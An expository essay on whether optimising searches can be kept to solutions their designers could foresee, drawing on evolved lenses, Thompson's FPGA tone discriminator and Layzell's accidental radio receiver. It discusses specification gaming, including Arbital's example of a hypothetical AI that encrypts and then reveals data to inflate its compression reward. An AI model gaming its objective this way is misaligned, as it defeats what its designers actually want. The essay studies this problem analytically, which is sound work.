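# Whether an optimising search can be confined to solutions its designer could have foreseen

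## What it means to foresee a solution

An optimising search is a procedure that tries many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one and keeps those that score best. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, copy the better candidates with small random changes, score the copies, and repeat the cycle for many generations. Reinforcement learning is another such search, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers use these methods when they cannot work out a good answer directly, and the searches often return answers that nobody had imagined. Some of these answers are improvements, while others exploit a mistake in the scoring, a fault in a simulator or a physical effect that nobody had thought relevant. The question is whether a person who sets up a search can confine it to solutions that they could have foreseen.

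*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes a lens system that met the formal specification of its problem but included one lens more than 20 metres thick. The problem came from a friendly contest among human experts at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference, and specialists believed that no design better than the best entries existed. About fourteen years later, a team at Université Laval in Quebec ran an evolutionary algorithm on the same problem. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports that the algorithm's design had a blur spot, the smear a lens makes of a single point of light, of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm of the best human entry. The design was 23 metres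 long. Lehman and colleagues put the improvement at a factor of two, but the team's own papers report a gain of about that size for a different lens.

The designer is whoever writes the objective and sets up the search, here Gagné's team. The optimiser is the evolutionary algorithm, and its search space is every lens system it could produce, including those nobody on the team had thought of. The objective is the score that the optimiser improves. Lens designers use a merit function, which *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) describes as a measure of how far a configuration departs from ideal performance, so a lower number is better. Researchers in evolutionary computing call the objective a fitness function, and those in reinforcement learning call it a reward. The specification of the contest problem did not rule out a length of 23 metres.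 A second evolutionary algorithm, working on the same problem, returned a lens of ordinary size with a blur spot of 0.00393 mm, which Gagné and colleagues take to be a rediscovery of a human design from 1990.

The team also worked on a commercial problem with mechanical limits, including a maximum of 44 mm from lens to detector. The evolved lens met the limits and, on paper, outperformed by a factor of almost two a lens that an expert had designed in about 40 hours. Thibault and colleagues then simulated small manufacturing errors in 20 copies of each. The blur grew by an average of 300% in the expert's lens and 850% in the evolved one, which eliminated its advantage. The objective had not included robustness to such errors. An experienced designer rejects fragile shapes by eye, and the team conceded that this judgement is hard to quantify. Lehman and colleagues see the same pattern in other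 cases, where objectives leave out what experts know implicitly and nobody thinks to exclude solutions that seem ridiculous.

### The dispute over whether machines can surprise

Before electronic computers existed, people already argued over what a machine's makers can foresee. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine originated nothing and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She held that its users needed to know the series of operations, but they did not need to have worked the formula through or to know the results already. She expected the engine to be useful for calculations too long for people to carry out.

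A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing answered a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He thought the opposite view rested on the false assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. The familiar version of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, is stronger than her sentence, which, as Turing pointed out in a footnote, does not contain the word "only".

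Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines might develop, in the words of the article's subtitle, "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". His main example was a checkers program that scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest score. The learning version also stops from time to time to review past games and resets the weights to those that best fit the games won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build,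 but he worried about the delay. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs on the rule of maximum productivity might be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsalable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he maintained that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

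### Three meanings of "could have foreseen"

These writers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "could have foreseen". The phrase can mean that the designer had imagined the solution beforehand, or that the designer could have derived it with feasible effort from what was then known. It can also mean that someone could derive it from a complete description of the program and its surroundings, given unlimited time.

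People can derive a solution they had not imagined beforehand. Turing's paper gives the example of a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Few readers have the answer in mind when they meet the problem, but they can derive it in about a minute. The number has to be a perfect square, the range contains seven of those, and only 81 fits, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Another of Turing's examples shows that a result can be derivable in principle but not with feasible effort. He had a short program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. A person with the full program could have worked out any reply by hand, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the next one.

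Samuel claims that a program's output can in principle be derived from its instructions and inputs, which Wiener had more or less granted. Wiener's claim concerns what people can work out in the time they have, and Samuel's argument does not refute it. Turing's surprises show only that he had not imagined what the machine would do. By his own account, he could often have predicted it by calculating more carefully. Commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had underrated computers, Samuel wrote that Wiener had not foreseen their later progress and could not have done so. Here Samuel was himself referring to what a person could feasibly work out, since he can hardly have meant that this progress could not be derived even from a complete description of the world in 1952.

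For a designer, the useful question is whether they could have worked out a solution with feasible effort. A search that could return only what the designer had already imagined would only rank a list that the designer could have scored item by item. If a solution is foreseeable whenever it can be derived in principle, the restriction excludes almost nothing that a digital search returns, even though for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. The drawback of the feasible-effort sense is that it comes in degrees. It depends on who makes the effort, how long they spend and what they know, so two competent people can reasonably disagree about whether a given solution was foreseeable.

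### Foreseeing a solution and foreseeing a property

Solution-level foresight is knowing in advance which solutions a search may return. Property-level foresight is knowing in advance only that any solution it returns will have a certain property. For example, before finding 81, a reader of Turing's puzzle knows that any answer will be a perfect square. The commercial lens is a practical example. Nobody on the team knew what shapes the algorithm would produce, and the result had two oddly thick elements that a human designer would probably have avoided. But the team could know that any accepted lens would fit within 44 mm, because a longer one would not have counted as a solution.

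Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the machine's teacher. He thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine but still able, to some extent, to predict what it would do.

A single property can cover an unlimited number of solutions, so a designer can often establish that solutions will have it even when there are too many to list. This rules out only the solutions that lack that property. The 44 mm limit kept the lens short but did not limit its sensitivity to manufacturing errors. Someone has to think of each property that matters, state it, and have a reliable way to check whether a candidate has it.

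### Unforeseen maxima

A solution the designer did not anticipate may be exactly what they hoped for. An undesirable one can be an "unforeseen maximum", a term from the entry *Unforeseen maximum* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want). An unforeseen maximum is an option that the designer did not consider, that scores higher on the objective than the option they had in mind, and that is worse by the designer's own standards.

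The definition is easier to use in symbols. Let *U* be the objective and *V* the designer's own values. Let *N* be the set of options that the designer has considered, and *M* the larger set that the optimiser can reach. Write E[*U* | π] for the score on *U* that one should expect from option π. The designer looks through *N*, finds that π₁ has the highest expected score, sees that π₁ is also good by *V*, and concludes that *U* is a sound objective. There is an unforeseen maximum if the best option in *M* is some other option, π₀, such that

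E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁], and

E[*V* | π₀] is far below E[*V* | π₁].

The designer's reasoning about *N* may be faultless. The error is to treat the best option in *N* as the best option in *M*.

In the lens contest, *U* rewards a small blur spot, the best entry of 1990 can stand for π₁, and the 23-metre system can stand for π₀. The *U* inequality plainly holds, but whether the *V* inequality holds depends on whose values are used. An engineer who had to build the 23-metre system would find it useless. But Gagné and colleagues entered their results in a 2007 competition for machine-made work that rivals human work. There the system served as proof that the 1990 contest had not found the global optimum, so by that standard it was a success.

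Arbital's own example comes from a 2009 conference, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing its sensory data. He expected this objective to lead it towards science and art. In the discussion afterwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted data look random and will not compress until the key is revealed, when they shrink to almost nothing. Each disclosure therefore yields a huge gain, and the AI can repeat the process any number of times. Schmidhuber had apparently not imagined this option, but Yudkowsky derived it from the objective alone, without running a program, before the session was over, so it was foreseeable by the test of feasible effort.

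Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers some guesses about why people overlook such options. People may search for methods they would themselves find acceptable, so someone with a stuck jar does not consider dynamite. They may also leave out options that break familiar regularities, such as a lens longer than a bus. Or they may make a logical error, establishing that π₁ raises *U* without asking whether anything else raises it more. These are conjectures without experimental support, and the entry points out a difficulty for the first. Chess players look for the moves their opponents would most like to make, so people can search outside their own preferences when they make the effort to adopt another point of view.

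### Rich and narrow domains

How far a designer can close the gap between *N* and *M* depends on the domain. A domain is rich for a particular person when its search space is too large and irregular for that person to find all the best strategies, and its known rules do not let them easily exclude outcomes. Chess is far too large for anyone to search completely, but its rules still exclude some outcomes. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never stand on a dark one, however strong the player is.

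Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a domain that is not rich. It has 5,478 legal positions, including the empty board and counting rotated and mirrored positions separately, and a patient person could write down the best move in each. Wiener distinguished it from chess and checkers for this reason, describing it as a game with a complete theory in which each player can contemplate all the possibilities. A program that searches for good play and can only make legal moves cannot return a move missing from such a table, so *N* and *M* coincide and solution-level foresight is complete.

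A person can sometimes foresee all of a program's options even when the program is cleverer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls a system cognitively uncontainable for someone who cannot hold in mind all the options it might find. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable, and can do no better than draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. Arbital adds that this applies only to the game as a set of rules, since any actual machine that plays it is also a physical object in a world with many more states than the game's 5,478.

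A system can be impossible to confine to foreseen solutions because it is better at the task than the person watching. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the usual example. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played at least as well by making those moves. Spectators could still have property-level foresight, meaning they could expect Deep Blue to beat an ordinary player without knowing which moves it would make.

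A system can also be uncontainable because it searches where people do not, which need not involve any cleverness. Arbital suggests that most stories of algorithms doing surprising things are of this type, and the long lens is an example. The evolutionary algorithm, with a standard local optimiser to refine its candidates, varied the numbers that describe a lens and kept the variants with less blur. Unlike an optician, it had no built-in preference for lenses of the usual size. With effort, a designer can foresee surprises of this kind more easily than those of a superior player such as Deep Blue, because the designer can consider what happens when a neglected variable becomes very large but cannot become the better chess player simply by deciding to.

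### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once something has happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about it before telling their stories, because many of the results are easy to understand afterwards, and a reader may conclude that the experimenters should have foreseen them.

The lens shows how hindsight can mislead, making a solution that was derivable only in principle seem like one the designer could have worked out quickly. A reader who already knows about the 23 metres has one fact to explain, and one missing limit explains it. Before the run, the designer had a specification that left many things open, such as weight, the cost of the glass or the effect of mounting an element a tenth of a millimetre off centre, and had no sign of which would matter. Deriving the result in advance would have meant surveying everything the specification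 omitted.

Reports of surprise can mislead in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective. They reasonably argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. Such a report is good evidence that nobody had imagined the result, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have derived it, as Turing's admission about his hurried calculations shows.

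Predictions recorded before a search begins are better evidence than either, and the 1990 contest provides something close. Skilled designers received the problem ahead of the conference, had good reason to look for the best answer, and published their results long before the evolved lens existed. Their best entry had a larger blur spot than the 23-metre design. Either none of them thought of making the system extremely long, or those who did dismissed the idea as absurd. Nobody wrote a limit on length into the problem.

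## An evolved circuit that used the physics of its chip

The algorithm that found the 23-metre lens scored its candidates by calculation, so the scores could depend only on the optics in the team's software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search run on real hardware at the University of Sussex. Adrian Thompson loaded each candidate circuit onto a chip and scored its behaviour. Researchers call this intrinsic hardware evolution, while in extrinsic evolution software simulates the circuit. When the circuit is real, any physical effect in the chip can change its score, even one the designer has not thought of.

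### The chip and the task

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small electronic units called cells. A memory on the chip sets what each cell does and how it connects to the others, so writing new bits to the memory changes the circuit. Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. It sends each of its four neighbours either the result or a signal received from another neighbour. Thompson limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with one input and one output in fixed positions.

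He knew in advance that no candidate could damage the chip by joining two outputs together, because the chip's internal connections carry signals in one direction only. This clear case of property-level foresight let the algorithm try any string of bits on the real chip without a safety check.

The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, voltages that jump between high and low. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). Ideally, the output would be 5 volts for one and zero for the other. The task would be trivial with a clock, or with outside components such as a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that passed through all 100 in a row would come out after half a microsecond, whereas the faster wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time. A workable circuit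 would need feedback loops, in which a cell's output later affects its own input, to produce behaviour thousands of times slower than its parts. Thompson reports that many people thought this impossible.

### The search

A string of 1,800 bits, called the genotype, held the settings of the 100 cells, with 18 bits for each. Thompson began with 50 random strings. To score one, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the string and fed ten half-second tones to the input, five of each frequency in random order. An analogue integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading for each tone. The score was

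fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ Σ₁ *i* − *k*₂ Σ₁₀ *i* |

Here *i* is the integrator's reading at the end of a tone, Σ₁ adds the readings for the five 1 kHz tones and Σ₁₀ adds those for the five 10 kHz tones. The constants are *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars make a negative difference positive, so either tone may produce the high output. Thompson allowed both options because he thought a search succeeds more easily when the problem has more solutions. The best circuit switched from one option to the other during the run.

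The two constants correct a fault in the objective. A circuit that only connects the input to the output cannot distinguish the tones, but the integrator's readings for the two waves still differ by about 0.7%. With both constants set to 1, this small difference gave such circuits a score, and the search could not improve on them. Thompson therefore measured the effect and chose constants that gave a plain connection a score of zero. This is a patch, meaning a change to the objective or the environment that excludes a solution the designer has already seen. Thompson also abandoned an earlier objective that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Searches with that objective failed, and he stresses that a score must reward very small improvements.

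To make the next generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and produced 49 others from parents chosen by rank. It often combined parts of two parents and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each string. Each evaluation took about five seconds. The run lasted 5,000 generations, or two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

That makes roughly 250,000 evaluations, while there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹, possible strings. The sample was also clustered, because the 50 strings had become closely related before the scores began to rise. Neither Thompson nor the algorithm could examine more than a tiny fraction of the search space.

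The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying the input to the output. At generation 2,550, its output had waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

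### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and removed everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. He then went back to the full circuit and had a program pick cells at random, fix their outputs at 0 or 1, and keep each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. The automatic test missed the effects of some cells because they were so slight, so he checked for these by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He found that 32 cells were enough for the circuit to work.

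Some of the cells that Thompson could not hold constant without harming the circuit had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant, in the top left corner, caused stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Either way, the circuit had an unlisted input, meaning a signal that affects a system although the designer did not count it among the inputs.

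Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later tried to work out how the circuit kept time. This was difficult because test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, as Layzell had pointed out in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998). Routing an internal signal to one of the chip's pins sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it altogether. Thompson and Layzell began by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. According to this diagram, whenever the input went high, most of the circuit would settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input fell.

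Their measurements agreed with the diagram, which made the circuit harder to explain. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow wave and for 50 in each cycle of the fast one. Within 0.2 microseconds of the end of a high pulse, the output took the correct value for a pulse of that length, although the circuit had apparently been inactive during the pulse. They monitored power consumption, probed the feedback loops and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips worked.

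They then went back through the evolutionary record to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. It had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which had not responded. The two differed only in details that should not matter in digital logic, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. A designer who treated logically equivalent circuits as interchangeable would have discarded the change that first made the circuit respond to frequency.

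Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden circuit activity, self-heating and metastability (a condition in which a gate hovers between its two states). Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. They explained how the rest of the circuit amplified this small effect into a clean output. They also explained the role of the unconnected cells. These cells lay on or beside signal paths where tiny delays were critical, and they apparently adjusted those delays.

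Two specialists could not identify the timing mechanism even by studying the finished circuit, so nobody could feasibly have derived it in advance. Samuel's claim that a machine's output contains only what people have put in fits this case badly. Thompson wrote the objective, but the scores came from voltages measured on the chip, and no instruction in his program described the effect the circuit used for timing. He did foresee the general character of the result, because he had set up the experiment to let circuits use physical behaviour that digital design suppresses.

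A circuit with feedback can work for a long time and then change its behaviour without warning, and short tests during evolution would not reveal this. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the finished circuit showed that each high half-cycle of the input returned the logic to the same stable state, so they judged such a delayed failure highly unlikely. They did not need to know how the circuit measured time to show this.

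### Temperature and position on the chip

The temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution, and Thompson found that the circuit worked faultlessly over that 10 °C range. At 31.2 °C it also handled other frequencies, giving a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady zero for any input below 1.6 kHz.

The circuit began to show faults outside the temperature range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the slow tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. He was not surprised, since the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. The objective had tested circuits only at the temperatures of those few weeks, so a high score was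 no evidence that a circuit would work at others.

He also loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that was best in the old position lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance. When he moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit again lost some of its score, but another one worked perfectly there.

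Popular retellings often give the number of working cells as 37, where Thompson's 1996 paper gives 32, and claim that the circuit worked on only one chip. Thompson did not test a second chip in the 1996 experiment. Thompson and Layzell later tested the circuit on a nominally identical chip and reported that it performed worse, but not that it failed completely. *Creatures from primordial silicon*, an early press report by Davidson, describes a circuit that tells the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart, whereas the 1996 paper describes only tones. Thompson was the circuit's designer, since he wrote the objective, but he did not know how it worked. Davidson instead remarks that Thompson could not ask the designer how the circuit worked because it had no designer.

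### Design rules as a way of confining a search

Conventional design rules would have excluded this circuit, and Thompson dropped them on purpose. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) explains the reasons for the rules. A digital designer treats each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through intermediate states as they switch, so the on-off model is accurate only if those states cannot affect the rest of the circuit. A clock ensures this by making the parts of the circuit act in step, after each has had time to settle. Designers also divide circuits into self-contained modules with few connections between them, so that fluctuations inside one module do not affect the others. They use feedback loops only where a clock or a local timing signal controls when the loops act.

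These rules make circuits predictable enough for people to design. Without them, Thompson explains, a designer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the device, which is impractical. An evolutionary search does not need these equations, because it only measures what each circuit does. Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* describes the space of circuits open to evolution as far larger than the space human designers work in.

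Design rules shrink the space that a search explores, but they do not let the designer foresee the particular solution it returns. A search limited to clocked, modular circuits would still have a vast number to choose from and could return one that nobody had imagined. Unlike Thompson with his evolved circuit, though, the designer would know that any circuit returned would behave as its logic diagram predicts on any sound chip of that type, within the manufacturer's limits on temperature and voltage.

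A search that must follow the rules cannot find circuits that break them. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, although he admitted that a designer of genius might prove him wrong. He and Layzell later added that conventional structures may be harder to improve through small successive changes, so restricting a search to them could make it less likely to succeed. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley give a commercial reason for interest in evolved circuits. Electronics firms want ever more complex behaviour, but design by traditional rules depends on human effort, which has become a bottleneck.

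### Evolving under varied conditions

Thompson hoped to make evolved circuits dependable without restoring the design rules. At the end of his 1996 paper, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, each at a different temperature and with a range of supply voltages. The score would reflect performance under all these conditions, so a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would be marked down for failing on the others. The search would take no longer because the chips could run in parallel.

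According to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, he went on to build equipment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron. It exposed candidate circuits to a set of controlled conditions during evolution to make the final circuit more robust. Thompson and Layzell (2000) also studied how to make evolved circuits robust, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Researchers at Sussex later applied the idea within a single reconfigurable array of transistors and evolved circuits that worked in several areas of it.

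With this method, the designer requires the circuit to work across the whole range of conditions and leaves the search free to achieve this by any physical means. The designer gives up the general argument that the rules supply, which is that a clocked circuit should work on an untested chip because its design does not depend on the details that vary between chips. Success on ten chips is only inductive evidence that an evolved circuit will work on an eleventh. Thompson acknowledged that no experiment could cover every combination of conditions and that success was not certain. Ten chips in one laboratory also share the same surroundings, and a circuit could depend on these. At least one evolved circuit has turned out to use signals from outside the device.

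Some engineers accept that a circuit will depend on its conditions, and search again when the conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes evolvable hardware for space missions that would redesign its own circuits during operation, at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. This could keep equipment working where a fixed design would fail, but each new search may produce a circuit that no engineer has examined. Whitley and colleagues mention a more limited use, in which engineers ran a genetic algorithm on each finished chip to correct the timing of its clock signals. This search adjusts only the timing of a circuit that people have designed.

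### A revival on modern chips

Experiments like Thompson's became difficult when Xilinx discontinued the type of chip he had used. Xilinx had published what each of the chip's configuration bits did, but manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this information secret and often encrypted it. The difficulty remained until engineers reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock in a block of 96 units, and published their code so that others could repeat the work.

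Fully configuring those units takes 864 bits each, or about 83,000 in total, which was too many to search. The team therefore allowed connections only between adjacent units, with at most two inputs and one logical function per unit. These limits made the search space much smaller but, unlike conventional design rules, did not separate the circuit's behaviour from the physics of the chip.

One task was to produce pulses at a set frequency, as in an earlier experiment by Thompson. The objective rewarded circuits whose pulse count over one second was close to the target. Within 100 generations the search found a circuit with the maximum score, but its pulses were irregular and its measured frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. The team suggested several possible causes, including that a one-second test was too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

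They then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. One evolved circuit on three chips is a small sample, and the comparison favours the hand-designed oscillator because it did not have to hit a target. But the evolved circuit was still much less portable than Thompson's had been when he moved it across his chip. In 2021 the team was still working on a repeat of Thompson's tone discriminator.

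The revival made these experiments cheap and repeatable, but it did not make the evolved circuits more predictable. Whitley and colleagues regard it as wasteful to ignore physical quirks of individual chips that a search could use. They also acknowledge that most work on evolved circuits relies on simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. A search in simulation cannot use a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, but the circuits it produces may still fail on a real chip if they depend on something the simulator gets wrong.

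## An evolved oscillator that became a radio receiver

Thompson's tone discriminator used physical effects within its own chip. His colleague Paul Layzell ran a search at Sussex for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Some of the resulting circuits were radio receivers, which scored well by picking up signals from elsewhere in the room. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment.

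### The motherboard and the objective

Layzell built a test board, the evolvable motherboard, so that he could measure any point of an evolved circuit, which is not possible on an FPGA. The board is a triangular grid of wires, 48 by 48, with about 1,500 electronic switches that join the wires. Transistors or other components plug into it, and a computer connects them by setting the switches one after another, in less than a millisecond. Layzell estimated that about 10⁴²⁰ circuits are possible. The switches are semiconductor devices that each act as a small resistor and store a little charge, so they can affect how a circuit behaves.

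In a conventional oscillator, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the rate. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. He gave the search ten transistors and a target of 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz).

Other researchers had already encountered aliasing, which happens when equipment samples a fast signal too infrequently, so that the readings look like those of a slower one. *Evolving oscillators in silico*, a 1999 paper on circuits evolved in FPGAs, reports oscillators that scored well because of aliasing, even though they ran at a multiple of the target frequency. Layzell avoided the problem by sending each circuit's output straight to a converter that turned frequency into voltage. The converter responded to signals stronger than 10 millivolts (mV) and produced between 0 and 6 volts in proportion to their frequency,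 with 3 volts for the target.

After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the converter to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart. The score was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* > 60 Hz

fitness = *a*, if *f* ≤ 60 Hz

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output (the size of its swings) and *f* is its average frequency. *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so *f*min/*f*max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and lower for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals the target and falls to zero at 0 Hz and at 50 kHz. The converter's constant *k* is 3 volts divided by 25,000 Hz, or 0.00012 volts per hertz.

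The first term rewards any output that swings, even if it is only noise. Layzell included it because a network of transistors oscillates only when its voltages and currents have quite precise values, which a random circuit is extremely unlikely to have. His preliminary experiments, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of real oscillation, had confirmed this. With this term added, a circuit that amplified noise scored better than one that did nothing, so the search had something to improve.

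### Circuits that amplified a nearby computer

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 mV. Bird and Layzell call these the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 mV with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from desktop computers in the laboratory.

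A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that its input draws almost no current and does not drain the tiny voltage the aerial collects. The circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded to people. Their output voltage rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close, and fell if the person touched electrical earth. Electrometers, which detect electric charge, behave the same way, and this confirmed the high impedance.

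Nobody had intended the tracks to be an aerial. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a later account by Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), originally included the words "We achieved this" in its description of the aerial. The journal published a correction because its editors had added the phrase, which misrepresented the experiment. The corrected text credits the circuits. How the search arrived at the arrangement is unknown, but Bird guessed that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" (quoted in Boing Boing, *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*, 2002).

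A worked example shows why these circuits scored so well. The numbers are illustrative and take amplitude in volts, since Bird and Layzell do not give its unit. Suppose a circuit picks up a signal and amplifies it to 0.03 volts, with an average frequency of 24,000 Hz and readings that range from 22,800 to 25,200 Hz. The ratio of lowest to highest is 0.905, and the last bracket is 25,000 − 1,000 = 24,000. The score is

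0.03 + 0.00012 × 0.905 × 24,000 ≈ 2.64

A true oscillator with an amplitude of 0.1 volts, an average of 24,900 Hz and a ratio of 0.99 would score about 3.06. The receiver scores 86% of that without generating any oscillation. A circuit that also amplified noise to 0.03 volts, but produced no frequency the converter could register, would score 0.03.

The samples covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well, and their fluctuations showed up only when someone examined the finished circuits with an oscilloscope. A longer test would have given these signals lower scores, but it would not have excluded a steadier signal from outside, because the converter measured only the circuit's output and could not detect where the signal came from. To find the source, the designer would have had to switch off the computers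 or move the board.

Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum from British mains wiring, and set the 60 Hz limit so that the converter would not count it as oscillation. By the formula, this hum could have added at most 0.006 to a score. A steady signal at 25 kHz, which the limit did not block, could add 3, about 500 times as much.

It is unclear whether Layzell could have foreseen the receiver with feasible effort. He knew that the objective rewarded amplifiers and that circuits can pick up stray signals, and engineers have long known that computers emit radio waves. Someone who asked what else in the room oscillated faster than 60 Hz might well have thought of the computers. The receiver was therefore easier to foresee than Thompson's timing mechanism, which two specialists could not identify even afterwards. But that question stands out only in hindsight, and Layzell would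 have had to ask similar ones about every other object in the laboratory. He told Salon (*When machines breed*, 2004) that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might to a child who solves a problem in an original way.

### Other dependencies on the laboratory

The board had already produced a circuit that depended on laboratory equipment. In an early experiment, Layzell evolved a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. After 2,500 generations, a two-transistor circuit scored about 133,000 out of 140,000, although it had no connection to the 0-volt line that would normally complete it. The current returned through the 10-million-ohm impedance of the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working. Its scores hardly changed when he tried it with other transistor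 boards, so a check for reliance on particular components would have missed its reliance on the oscilloscope.

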